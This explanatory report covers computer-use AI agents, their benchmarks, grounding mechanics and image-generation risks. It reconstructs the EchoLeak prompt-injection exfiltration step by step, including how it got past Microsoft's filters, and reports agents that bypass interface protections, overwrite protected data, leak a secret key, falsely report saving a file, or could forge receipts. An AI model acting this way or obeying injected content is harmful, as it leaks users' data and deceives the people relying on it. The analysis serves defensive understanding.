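# AI agents that read screens, make images and act through interfaces: access, risks and permissions

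## What are screen-reading agents, and what can they do now?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by observing its interface and issuing clicks, keystrokes and similar commands. A user types a request in plain language, such as to file last week's travel expenses, and the agent opens the programs, reads what they show, fills in the fields and presses the buttons. Some agents can operate a whole desktop, while browser agents work only inside a web browser. In about two years, computer-use agents have gone from an error-prone experiment for developers to products that subscribers run on their own mail, files and accounts.

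A chatbot answers in text and leaves its user to take any action. A macro acts, but it replays a fixed script, so if a button has moved or an unexpected dialog box opens, it clicks on the wrong thing and carries on. A computer-use agent keeps checking the screen and chooses its next action based on what it finds there. It is harder to distinguish from agents that call application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which one program sends structured requests to another. An API-calling agent books a meeting by sending the calendar service a date and a list of guests, without looking at the calendar on screen. Most current products do both, so in practice "computer-use agent" covers any system that can work through the screen, even if it often uses another method.

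Screen-reading agents interpret the screen with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. That text can be a command to click or type, so the kind of model that describes a photograph can also operate a program.

A screen-reading agent runs in a loop. Software around the model captures a screenshot, a structured description of the interface, or both. The model outputs an action, and the software carries it out and captures the screen again. A short job takes around thirty rounds, and a long one can take several hundred.

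Much of what the agent sees while working on a task is untrusted content, meaning anything on the screen that someone other than the user or the application's developer may have written, such as an incoming email or a product review. Prompt injection happens when the agent wrongly obeys such content as an instruction, and an outsider can exploit this to use the agent against its user.

### Why use the screen at all?

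A direct connection to a program is usually better where one exists. But much software has none, or has one that covers only a fraction of what its menus can do, and developers won't build one for every old program. When Anthropic released its first model with computer use in October 2024, it wrote that "we're teaching it general computer skills" instead of making a special tool for each task, as Jackson (2024) reported in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer*. The case for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two years later was much the same. Franzen (2026) explained in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that a model that handles screens spares developers from building a dedicated integration for every application.

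Agents that work through a screen are still slower than those with a direct connection, and more prone to error. Each step needs a new screenshot and another call to a large model, whereas an API might need only a single request. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, found that agents took tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few, mostly because of the model calls for planning and reflection. Agents have since narrowed that gap and may now be faster than people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task, in simulation, on part of a benchmark, while skilled people take a median of roughly 1.6 hours per task on the full set. The agent did not get everything right in those 40 minutes.

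The screen can also change before an agent acts on what it saw. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes a travel-booking task in which a promotional pop-up drifts across the page. Agents found the close button, but it had moved by the time they clicked.

Models that can use both routes choose differently between them. In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and direct file operations, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between those and the visible interface. GPT-5.5 used about a quarter as many output tokens (the units of generated text that providers charge for) as Claude, which reduced its cost to about $25.50 per task, against $33.60 for Claude. The two earned about the same partial credit, but GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks and Claude completed 18.2%.

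One purchase-order task suggests why bypassing a program's interface can backfire. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked more through the interface and kept the workbook intact, though it then missed one of the approvals it needed. XLANG Lab treats this comparison of strategies as descriptive, because it comes from a single run per model and a model's working style is hard to separate from its general ability. Still, an agent that edits the raw file bypasses the warnings and locks in the program's interface.

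### From the first public beta to the desktop agents of 2026

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first AI model to offer computer use in public beta, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's upgraded Claude AI model outperforms OpenAI-o1 in coding*. It worked from screenshots and counted how many pixels to move the cursor. Jackson reports that it handled scrolling, dragging and zooming badly, and could miss a notification that appeared and disappeared between two screenshots. In a test of booking flights, it succeeded 46% of the time. One user paid about $1.30 to have it open and categorize a single web address, and during a coding demonstration it left the task to browse photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Even so, its score on the main benchmark at the time was nearly double the next best system's.

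OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, a browser agent, and Google DeepMind released its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model later that year. By mid-2026, such products also worked outside the browser. *OSWORLD 2.0* names Anthropic's Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw as agents that browse, manage files, write and run code, and operate desktop applications for users.

Computer use then became a main selling point. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, presenting it as the world's best model for computer use. The launch included a demonstration video in which the agent ordered food while coding a game, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* again listed computer use among the improvements.

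### How the benchmarks set and score their tasks

Most claims about progress rest on one family of tests. *OSWorld* (Xie et al., 2024) contains 369 tasks on a real operating system, using ordinary programs such as a web browser, an office suite and an image editor. Testers often drop the eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, leaving 361. The agent gets an instruction and a machine in a prepared state, and works with mouse and keyboard commands. A script then checks the machine's end state. As Epoch AI's *OSWorld* page explains, success depends on this check, not on the agent's own report that it has finished. Each task is scored as pass or fail.

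These tasks are short, taking a person a median of about two minutes. People initially completed 72.36% of them and the best AI system 12.24%, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. According to the same site, a July 2025 revision called OSWorld-Verified corrected faulty tasks, made the checking scripts more robust and updated the applications and websites.

WebArena, another of the earlier benchmarks, takes a similar approach but covers only the web. It tests agents on reproducible versions of everyday websites, so every agent sees the same pages. XLANG Lab describes both WebArena and the first OSWorld as real interactive environments whose tasks are mostly short and narrow.

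By June 2026, the top scores on OSWorld-Verified were nearing the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, the average first-attempt success rate over five runs with at most 100 steps per task. It also lists 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 78.4% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three scores exceed the original human score, but the comparison is loose because people did the tasks before they were corrected.

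OSWorld 2.0, released that same month, replaces the two-minute chores with 108 long workflows. In one, the agent must claim travel expenses through a legacy portal. It has to follow a tutorial document, pull the right amounts from messy receipts, match them against bank charges, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email changes the task. At one point the evidence is inconsistent, and the agent should stop and ask the user, who is played by another AI model. The workflows run on 31 self-hosted websites and a range of desktop programs, so the designers can control what the agent encounters and inspect the results of its actions.

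Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, because a single pass-or-fail result is too coarse for work like this. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent satisfies. According to Epoch AI, the strict score counts only tasks in which the agent satisfies every checkpoint. Scripts do most of the checking, while AI judges contribute 11.53% of the total score, mostly for questions such as whether an email suits its context.

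### The newest scores

The first results on OSWorld 2.0 were low. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored above 83% on OSWorld-Verified, completed 20.6% of the new tasks, at about $72 each. In XLANG Lab's breakdown by length, no model completed any workflow that would take a person more than 163 minutes. The agents failed because they dropped constraints from the instructions, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted without checking, although they could click and write code well enough.

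Newer models beat those results within months. By September, OpenAI had reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the tasks that run offline. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89% partial and 55% strict on OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the test, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The previous best for a Claude model was 87% and 53%.

| Model | Test | Partial | Strict | Reported by |
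|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | OSWorld 2.1 | 89% | 55% | Mowshowitz |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0, offline subset | 72.6% | – | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld 2.0, offline subset | 70.2% | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OSWorld 2.0, offline subset | 65.7% | – | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 54.8% | 20.6% | *OSWORLD 2.0* |

The top two rows are not directly comparable, so the 16-point gap between them does not establish a lead of that size for Anthropic. The test versions differ, and OpenAI's figure covers only the tasks that run without internet access. Scores also vary with the settings. In Anthropic's own table, relayed by the website Tabbit, Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, about five points above OpenAI's figure for the same model. According to OpenAI's footnote, its Claude numbers follow the official settings, not the modified tasks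 and grading in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.1. Differences of a few points between companies therefore probably mean little. The rise since June is far too large for differences in settings to explain, even if the revised version of the test accounts for some of it.

The 55% figure matters more to a user than the 89%, because an expense claim with one wrong field comes back. If an agent missed 11% of checkpoints at random, with about 27 in each task, it would complete only about 4% of tasks without an error. It completes 55%, so the misses must be concentrated in particular tasks. If 55% of tasks earn full marks and the overall average is 89%, the remaining tasks average about 76%. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.8 in June gives 43%. So the unfinished work has changed from jobs that the agent left half done to jobs that look nearly complete but contain a few errors,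 which are presumably harder for a busy person to spot.

### What a task score leaves out

A task score measures whether the agent produced the result the user asked for and mostly excludes whatever else it did along the way. XLANG Lab separately checked some of its tasks for side effects. In one, an agent uploaded a code project as instructed but published a secret access key with it. Across 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents also bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, typically when something blocked the normal route.

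Models with similar capabilities can also differ widely in how carefully they act. OpenAI tested several models on computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior, without the extra protections its products normally add. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4%, Claude Opus 5 scored 11.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0%, where lower is better. The models rank in the same order on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well they complete tasks, so capability and care are somewhat related. But Astra leads Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 by only 72.6% to 70.2%, while Opus 5's score on the misbehavior test is nearly five times Astra's. Because this is OpenAI's internal test and its own model came first, the exact ratio should carry less weight than the finding that the gap is much wider than on OSWorld 2.0.

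OSWorld 2.0 also doesn't test how agents handle hostile content. The messages that arrive in the middle of a task are genuine updates. In the purchase-order workflow, for example, a new chat message overrides an earlier rule, and an agent that ignores it gets the task wrong. A stranger can send a message of the same form to a real inbox. To do well on the benchmark, an agent must pay close attention to instructions that appear on the screen, but it can do that without being able to tell a colleague's correction from an attacker's.

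## How does an agent turn a screen into a click?

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for keeping untrusted content from steering agents. It illustrates one round of the loop with an online store owner who asks an agent to copy a customer review into the Description field of a product page. The agent has to decide what to do, find the right spot on the screen and act there. It can get any of these steps wrong without the surrounding software reporting an error.

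### One round of the loop

In the setup that Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes, the developer's own application takes the screenshots and carries out the model's commands, because the model has no direct connection to the computer it operates.

The application often has to shrink the screenshot before sending it to the model. Recent Claude models accept images of up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 visual tokens, the units in which a model takes in an image. Anthropic counts these tokens by dividing the width and height by 28, rounding each result up and multiplying the two. A 2560×1600 screenshot comes to 92 × 58 = 5,336 tokens, so the API rejects it as too large. Shrunk to 1280×800, the same screenshot comes to 46 × 29 = 1,334 tokens.

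The model then encodes the image as lists of numbers, which it processes together with the text of the request. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) advises developers to put the text instruction before the screenshot. The model clicks more accurately if it already has the instruction when it processes the image.

Next comes the decision. Choudhary and colleagues write it as two functions, shown here without the subscripts that number the rounds:

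*a* = Generate(*U*, *H*, *o*)

*l* = Ground(*a*, *o*)

*U* is the user's instruction, *H* is the history the agent has kept from earlier rounds, and *o* is the current observation. Generate uses these to produce *a*, a semantic action consisting of an operation, a description of its target in words and any data it needs. In the store example, *a* is Type("Description Field", *v*), where *v* is the text of the review. Ground then uses *a* and *o* to produce *l*, a list of commands. Here *l* is a click at a point (*x*, *y*), which should lie inside the field, followed by typing *v*.

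An agent that should enter a review in the Description field may enter it in the Title field instead. If it decided to fill in Title, the mistake was in the Generate step. If it decided on Description but clicked on Title, the mistake was in the Ground step. Hostile content on the page can cause either mistake.

A single model call can perform both functions. For example, Fara-1.5, a family of small browser agents from Microsoft, is trained to write a short thought about the page and then one action, including its coordinates (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Fara-1.5*). Other systems divide the job. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested frameworks in which an orchestrator model breaks the task into subtasks and a second model operates the interface. In some of them, the second model only does the grounding, one step at a time.

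To execute the commands, the application converts the coordinates back to those of the real screen and issues the mouse and keyboard events. The agent then adds the finished step to its history and uses the resulting screen as its next observation.

Claude can also return several commands at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The application runs them in order and stops if one fails to run, because the typing goes into whatever the click selected. A click on the wrong field still runs without an error, so the text goes into that field, and the agent can discover the mistake only from the final screenshot.

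### Why scaling leads to missed clicks

Say the store owner's screen measures 2560×1600 pixels and the application shrinks the screenshot to 1280×800. The model gives coordinates for the image it received, so the application must double them. A click at (400, 300) in the image belongs at (800, 600) on the screen. If the developer forgets this, every click lands too far up and to the left. According to Anthropic, a scaling mistake usually shows up as a consistent offset in one direction.

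Doubling the coordinates also doubles the model's errors. Suppose the agent aims at the center of a Save button that is 24 pixels high on the screen, but its estimate is 10 pixels too low in the small image. The click then lands 20 pixels below the center on the screen. The button's bottom edge is only 12 pixels below the center, so the click misses by 8 pixels and lands on whatever is below the button.

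A click that is off vertically by *e* pixels in the image still hits a target *h* pixels high if *e* × *s* is less than *h*/2, where *s* is the scale factor. With *s* = 2 and *h* = 24, the error must be less than 6 pixels. A larger image of 2400×1500 would still fit within Claude's limit and would turn the same 10-pixel error into only about 11 pixels on the screen, so the click would hit. But that image takes 4,644 tokens, about three and a half times as many as the smaller one, and the calculation assumes that the model's error in pixels doesn't grow with the image.

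Small controls on high-resolution displays are the hardest to click when the screenshot is scaled down. By Anthropic's figures, a 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840×2160 screen shrinks to about 5 pixels at 1280×720. Anthropic's developers recommend a zoom command, which lets the model inspect one region at full resolution before clicking, or keyboard shortcuts, which require no aiming. They found no consistent gain from cutting the screenshot into tiles or drawing a coordinate grid over it.

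### Screenshots, accessibility trees and page structure

An agent can read the accessibility tree instead of pixels. This is the list of interface elements, with their roles and labels, that an operating system or browser supplies to screen readers. In a browser, the agent can also read the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal structure of the page, which contains every heading, box, link and script-inserted element, including those the user can't see.

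| Format | What it shows | What it can hide | Typical cost per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Layout, pictures, and which window covers which | Content outside the visible area, and the exact bounds of controls | About 1,000–1,800 tokens |
| Accessibility tree | Roles, labels and states of elements | Controls without labels, and often which element blocks another | Often several thousand tokens |
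| DOM | The full structure and text of a web page | The page's rendered appearance, and everything outside the browser | Often 10,000–100,000 tokens before pruning |

Text formats vary enormously in how many tokens they use. *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey by Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), cites raw DOM inputs of up to 800,000 tokens, more than many models can take in at once. One pruning method it describes generates small filtering programs that reduce a page from more than 500 candidate elements to fewer than 20. The filter can also remove the element that the task needs.

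An accessibility tree's usefulness depends on the labels that app developers write. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recorded phone tasks that researchers use to train and test agents. Of the images and controls that show no text of their own and so need a written description, only 57% had one. Among input controls, such as text fields, checkboxes and switches, the figure was 27%, or 31% if the hint text inside a field counts as a name. An agent reading such a tree can detect a field but often can't determine what belongs in it.

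Some of those unlabeled images are decorative, so the 57% is a lower bound. But people who recorded the tasks tended to touch elements that were better labeled than the others on the same screens, by 9 percentage points among tappable graphics without text. A test built from these recordings probably overstates how useful the tree is for the rest of the screen.

Screenshots and the tree can also differ in which elements appear usable at a given moment. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes a flight-booking page with a privacy dialog on top of it. The agent that worked from screenshots recognized the dialog but clicked in the wrong places until it ran out of steps. The agent that worked from the tree kept trying to use elements behind the dialog, which were still in its list. Screenshots can also leave out usable elements. Anthropic notes that the operating system draws certain dropdown menus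 outside the area that a browser screenshot captures, so the agent can open a menu and never see it.

Which format works better in tests depends heavily on the model. In the *A11y-Compressor* tests, the tree matched or beat the screenshot in every category of application, but the agent completed no more than a third of the tasks in any category with either format. Models that are better at locating things in images gain less from the tree. *ProjGuard* (2026) compared three formats on two stronger, though no longer current, models. One was set-of-marks, a screenshot with a label drawn on each element so that the model can refer to a label instead of giving coordinates.

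| Observation | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | 59.0% | 61.5% |
| Screenshot and accessibility tree | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| Set-of-marks | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Adding the tree made no difference to GPT-5.2's task completion and raised Claude's by 6.5 points, while labels on the screenshot helped neither model. Fara-1.5 is further evidence that pixels can be enough. It receives only screenshots and a shortened web address, without the DOM or the tree. Its largest version completed 72.3% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites, while GPT-5 with marked screenshots completed 57.7%. On WebVoyager, another web test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher, 90.6% to 89.3%. The models and their training differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the input format.

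When choosing what an agent reads, availability probably matters more than a few points of accuracy. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans several operating systems, runs its main tests on screenshots alone because every platform can supply them, while trees can be incomplete or missing. Developers also tend to rely on screenshots. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 40 open-source agents in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* and found that 58% used only screenshots, 15% used only structured descriptions and 27% used both. For browsers, where structure is easiest to get, *Building Browser Agents* (2025) favors using both, because accessibility snapshots hide some interactions or list them in an order that confuses the model.

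### Clicks, keys and code

An agent's action space is the set of commands available to it. OpenAI lists nine for its computer tool: click, double-click, scroll, type, wait, press keys, drag, move the pointer and take a screenshot. The current version of Anthropic's tool has 17, but the core commands are much the same across tools.

| Command | What the agent specifies | What the screen determines |
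|---|---|---|
| Click | A point | Which element is there |
| Drag | A path or an end point | Which item moves, and what it lands on |
| Scroll | A direction and distance | Which page or panel moves |
| Type | Text | Which field receives it |
| Key combination | Keys, such as Ctrl+C | Which program responds, and how |
| Wait | A number of seconds | Whether loading has finished |

Browser agents usually have shortcuts as well. Fara-1.5 can go straight to a web address, run a search or return to the previous page. It also has commands that don't act on the page, which let it store a fact for later, ask the user a question or end the task.

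Many agents mix such commands with code. Claude typically has a command line and a text editor alongside the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI shows GPT-6 Astra operating a desktop by sending Python programs that use PyAutoGUI, a library for controlling the mouse and keyboard. It also shows the model operating a browser through Playwright, a tool for automating web pages. A PyAutoGUI program may still click on coordinates, but Playwright can find an element by its name or its place in the page structure, so the agent doesn't need to supply coordinates.

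Using code reduces the number of calls to the model, since one program can fill in fifty rows of a form without fifty calls. Bai and colleagues describe ActionEngine, a system that compiles frequent interface patterns into reusable programs. It cut the cost from $0.71 to $0.06 and the time from 237.5 to 118.3 seconds. But the program may run for a long time without the model checking the screen. If the third row opens an error message, a script that doesn't check for errors types the other forty-seven rows into it.

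### How errors compound, and how agents recover

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will still fail most long tasks if a single mistake ruins the task and nothing corrects it. Its chance of success is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of steps, which is 74% for 30 steps, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. To finish 90% of 100-step tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

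If an agent makes a mistake on one step in a hundred but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and its chance of finishing a hundred steps rises to about 90%. Repairing those mistakes has the same effect as making a tenth as many. This calculation treats steps as independent, which they aren't. A misread instruction can spoil everything that follows, while opening the wrong menu usually takes only one extra click to fix.

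An agent usually checks a step by taking another screenshot. Claude usually ends a group of commands with one, and the application can attach one even if the model hasn't requested it. But a screenshot taken too early can miss content that is still loading. *WaitLens* (2026) uses a vision-language model to assess when an app has finished loading, and it still returned the screenshot too early in 15.64% of interactions. In one case, a shop's header was visible but its packages and purchase buttons had not yet appeared, and the model mistook the gap for intentionally empty space.

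The checking is often missing or faulty. Shao and colleagues confirmed 335 failures in the 40 agents they studied, and 119 of those failures produced wrong behavior without any signal to stop. One browser agent reported that it had saved a file when it hadn't written one. Another program reported a key press as successful before the operating system had redrawn the screen, so the next screenshot still showed the old state.

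In 65% of the applications, the software did not properly check whether the agent was making progress. One agent opened a dropdown menu and took a screenshot, which closed the menu, so the agent opened it again and would have repeated this indefinitely. The researchers started from bug reports and then searched the other applications for each confirmed defect. Their counts therefore show how widespread the flaws are in open-source code, but are weak evidence of how often users of commercial products will encounter them.

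Memory limits what an agent can check. A hundred screenshots at 1,334 tokens each add up to about 133,000 tokens, so many agents discard old ones. Fara-1.5 keeps the three most recent, along with all its earlier thoughts and actions. If a price appeared ten pages ago and the agent didn't record it, the agent has to return to that page.

After an agent detects an error, it can retry the action, switch from the mouse to the keyboard or try some other method, or go back to an earlier state. *WebOperator* (2025) prepares for going back by saving the accessibility tree before each action and noting the element it is about to use. When it returns to that page, it checks that the same element is still there in the same surroundings. It doesn't require the whole page to be identical, because live pages change so often that almost none would pass.

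Going back restores the page, but it can't recall an email or cancel an order, so actions like those have to be checked before the click. An agent should also stop at some obstacles. One web agent in Shao and colleagues' collection was searching for cakes when it ran into a test meant to keep out bots. It treated the test as an ordinary page and kept acting until it ran out of steps.

### Why a click has no fixed meaning

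The command click(640, 400) specifies a position on the screen but not what is there. In a mail program, clicking that point may open a message, send a draft or confirm a deletion, depending on what the screen shows when the click arrives. Similarly, pressing Enter starts a new line in a document but sends the message in many chat programs. An API request to delete message 512, by contrast, specifies both the operation and its object, so a simple rule can block it.

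The effect of clicking a given position also changes over time. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 176 tasks in old and new versions of 20 popular apps and found that only 44% kept the same sequence of actions after an update. Advertisements, promotions and personalized layouts move things around even without an update. A list of safe coordinates or a recording of an approved procedure would therefore go out of date quickly.

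A program that enforces rules on an agent's clicks has to know what is on the screen. For a click at (640, 400), it can look up the element at that point in the accessibility tree, if the element has a label. Even that may not be enough, because the effect of a button labeled "Continue" depends on a choice the user or agent made several pages earlier. Wu and Yang (2026), in *A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk*, argue that web, mobile and desktop agents need separate treatment partly because they differ in how much depends on such hidden state. A rule that works on a website may therefore fail on a desktop.

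The semantic action is easier to check because it describes the target in words. Google's *Computer use* guide says that recent Gemini models also return a reason with each action, which a reviewer can read. But the action and the reason record only what the agent means to do. Choudhary and colleagues distinguish the object the agent intends to act on from the object that receives the command, and the two can differ even when the agent has reasoned correctly.

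Shao and colleagues found an example in UI-TARS-desktop, an open-source agent. It typed a greeting in WhatsApp and then clicked the coordinates of the send button. The agent's own transparent status window covered the button and took the click, so the message was not sent. A reviewer who read "click Send" would have approved a command that did something else. This was harmless, but a dialog that opens between the screenshot and the click can put a Delete button in the same place.

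## What changes when the agent can also make images?

Many computer-use agents can now make images as well as read them. Such an agent can read a private document, turn part of it into an image and upload that image in a single run, without a person handling the file.

### Three ways to produce an image

Sometimes the model that reads the request also generates the image. OpenAI added this ability to GPT-4o, its main model at the time, in March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the method as autoregressive, meaning that the model produces the image as a sequence of pieces, computing each one from the request and the pieces before it. Software then converts the finished sequence into pixels. Because image generation was part of the general model, it could draw on the model's knowledge and transform pictures the user supplied, according to the addendum.

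An agent can instead call a separate image model. The agent's model writes a prompt and may attach pictures, such as a logo or a screenshot, and the surrounding software sends these to the image model. If that is a diffusion model, as OpenAI's earlier DALL·E was, it starts from random noise and removes some of it in each round until a picture that fits the prompt remains. The software returns the file, and the agent can look at it, request changes or use it.

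OpenAI's recent products work this way from the agent's side. ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, uses the image models GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a text check that runs before a request reaches them, but doesn't say whether they are diffusion or autoregressive models. The process can also involve more than one call. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) introduced a thinking mode that searches the web, reasons about the request and can generate several images from one prompt. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for Images 2.6, the successor to 2.5.

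The main safety difference between the two designs is what reaches the image generator. When one model does everything, any screenshot still in its context can influence the image. A separate image model receives only the prompt and the attachments, and software can check those before they reach it.

The agent can also make images by writing code. It can write a short program that plots a chart from a spreadsheet, or lay out a web page and take a screenshot of it. Code reproduces text and numbers exactly, so it suits charts and tables. But images made this way bypass the safeguards attached to image models. If an agent lays out a fake receipt as a web page, the receipt doesn't pass through the image filters, so only the checks on the agent's text and code can stop it. The receipt also carries no watermark unless the surrounding software adds one.

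### Pictures inside ordinary tasks

OpenAI says people create more than 3 billion images a week across ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, according to The Next Web. Most of them presumably come from people chatting, not from agents at work, but agents can use the same generator. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* lists it as available in ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex.

An agent preparing a slide deck might plot the sales chart with code and call an image model for the cover. The store owner from the earlier example might want a product photo with a plain white background instead of a cluttered kitchen. OpenAI says Images 2.5 is better than its predecessor at keeping details through such edits. If an edit changes the shape of a mug's handle, customers will receive a mug that doesn't match the listing.

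In software work, a generated image is often an intermediate step. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* describes users generating and revising visuals in Codex while they develop an app or design a product. An agent could generate a mock-up of a page, write the code for it, and compare a screenshot of the result with the mock-up.

### What screen access adds

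If the store owner asks for a banner with quotes from satisfied customers, the agent might add a customer's full name and town from the order list it has open. This would expose personal details without any attack, even though each step was reasonable. Image generators increasingly take in this kind of material. TechRadar's *'Not just generating images. It's thinking'* notes that Images 2.0 can draw on uploaded files and online sources. A filter that searches outgoing text for names or account numbers will miss them in a picture unless it also reads images.

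A person who generates an image in a chat window normally sees it before using it, but an agent can upload an image as soon as it has made it. Unless the product requires confirmation before the upload, a website's owner may first see a new banner when it is already on the public site.

Screen access also makes forgery less work. An agent can check an expense portal for the date, amount and merchant a receipt must show, then generate a matching receipt and upload it. If the portal rejects the file, the agent can read the error message and try again. It can forge identity papers and screenshots of payments or conversations in the same way. An agent might forge a document even when its user is honest. XLANG Lab found that agents on long office tasks guessed when they should have asked, and an agent that is missing a receipt could make one instead of asking for it.

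*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) cites press coverage from April 2025 of OpenAI's image generator producing fraudulent documents. Banks and insurers are adopting detection tools against AI-powered fraud, according to Magzter's *Do Tools That Claim to Detect AI Fakes Work*. But these sources concern people using image generators. Evidence on agents that make and submit a forgery in one run is thin, and for now the danger is inferred from agents' demonstrated abilities to make images and to act through interfaces. OpenAI's published image tests don't settle the question, because they score the response to a prompt and don't cover what happens afterward, such as submitting the image to a claims portal.

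An image made by one agent can also become another agent's input. An agent that finds a mock-up of a sales dashboard in a shared folder may mistake the invented figures for real ones. Images can hold long passages of text. When OpenAI tested its image models for dangerous knowledge, it had them write their reasoning and a final answer inside an image. A system that checks only the text passing between agents would miss text inside an image, and Microsoft (2025) warns that such an image can contain a prompt injection.

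### How displaying a picture can leak data

Data can leak through a picture even when no image model is involved. To display a picture stored on another server, a web page or chat window must request it by its web address. That address can include extra text, such as a customer number, and servers commonly log the addresses they receive. So if an attacker gets an assistant to write an image address with a secret in it, the user's software sends the secret to that server when it tries to display the picture, even if the picture doesn't exist.

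This is how EchoLeak worked, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like an ordinary business request but contains instructions for the assistant.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something sensitive. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files, and the attacker's email enters the model's input alongside internal documents.
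3. The model obeys the email and adds a picture to its answer, with confidential data in the picture's address.
4. The chat window tries to load the picture and thereby sends the data out. The employee clicks on nothing and sees at most a broken image.

The attack got past three Microsoft defenses. A classifier that looked for injected instructions missed the email because it was phrased as if for a human reader. A filter removed external links written in the usual notation but missed links in an alternative notation. The browser loaded pictures only from approved domains, but an approved Microsoft Teams service fetched outside addresses on request, so it passed the data along.

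Researchers at Aim Labs built a working attack using EchoLeak, a vulnerability in a widely used Microsoft product, in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on June 11, so customers didn't have to do anything. There was no evidence that anyone had used it against a real victim.

The basic trick was already two years old. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security blog's author reported it to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and Microsoft responded that May by restricting which images Bing Chat could load. EchoLeak got around the same kind of restriction by going through an approved service.

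Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft has since begun removing embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content. Microsoft says it aims to block known leak routes with fixed rules, so that an injection that fools the model still can't send anything out. That seems better than relying on the classifier, since an attacker can keep rewording an email until it passes.

An agent with a browser has more ways to leak private data, because it can open web addresses itself. OpenAI checks the whole address rather than the website's reputation, since a trusted site may redirect the visitor elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), the agent may automatically load an address only if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded it. The crawler is unlikely to have recorded an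 address that contains someone's private data. For unrecorded addresses, the agent must find another way to proceed or the user gets a warning.

The check covers only what the address reveals. Microsoft also describes covert channels, in which an attacker learns something from whether the agent acts at all, and a public address can be used this way. Other software can make the request before the agent's safeguards apply. Chat apps such as Telegram and Slack fetch links to show a preview, and PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* found that this exposes OpenClaw users on Telegram by default. PromptArmor sells security products, and it describes a demonstrated weakness rather than an incident.

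### What the image filters stop

When OpenAI receives a request for an image, a language model first compares the request with the company's policies and can refuse it. A second model, trained to reason about images and intent, then checks the text and pictures going into the generator, and checks the finished image before the user sees it.

OpenAI tested these layers with prompts written to produce forbidden images. With Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless image and the filters blocked 21.9%. The remaining 1.09% would have shown the user a forbidden image. That rate was 1.41% for Flare and 1.64% for the older Images 2.0, but the differences were not statistically significant. The rates would be far lower for ordinary users, because few of them try to break the rules.

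The filters are weakest in the category for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, which probably includes forgery. Among prompts that didn't end in a harmless image, they stopped 78% in this category and 99% in the sexual category. Of all prompts in the wrongdoing category, 2.86% got a forbidden image through. I suspect this category is harder to filter because harmful images can look the same as legitimate ones. That would apply especially to forged documents, which OpenAI doesn't report separately. A fake receipt looks like any other receipt, and the same picture may be a legitimate prop for a training course.

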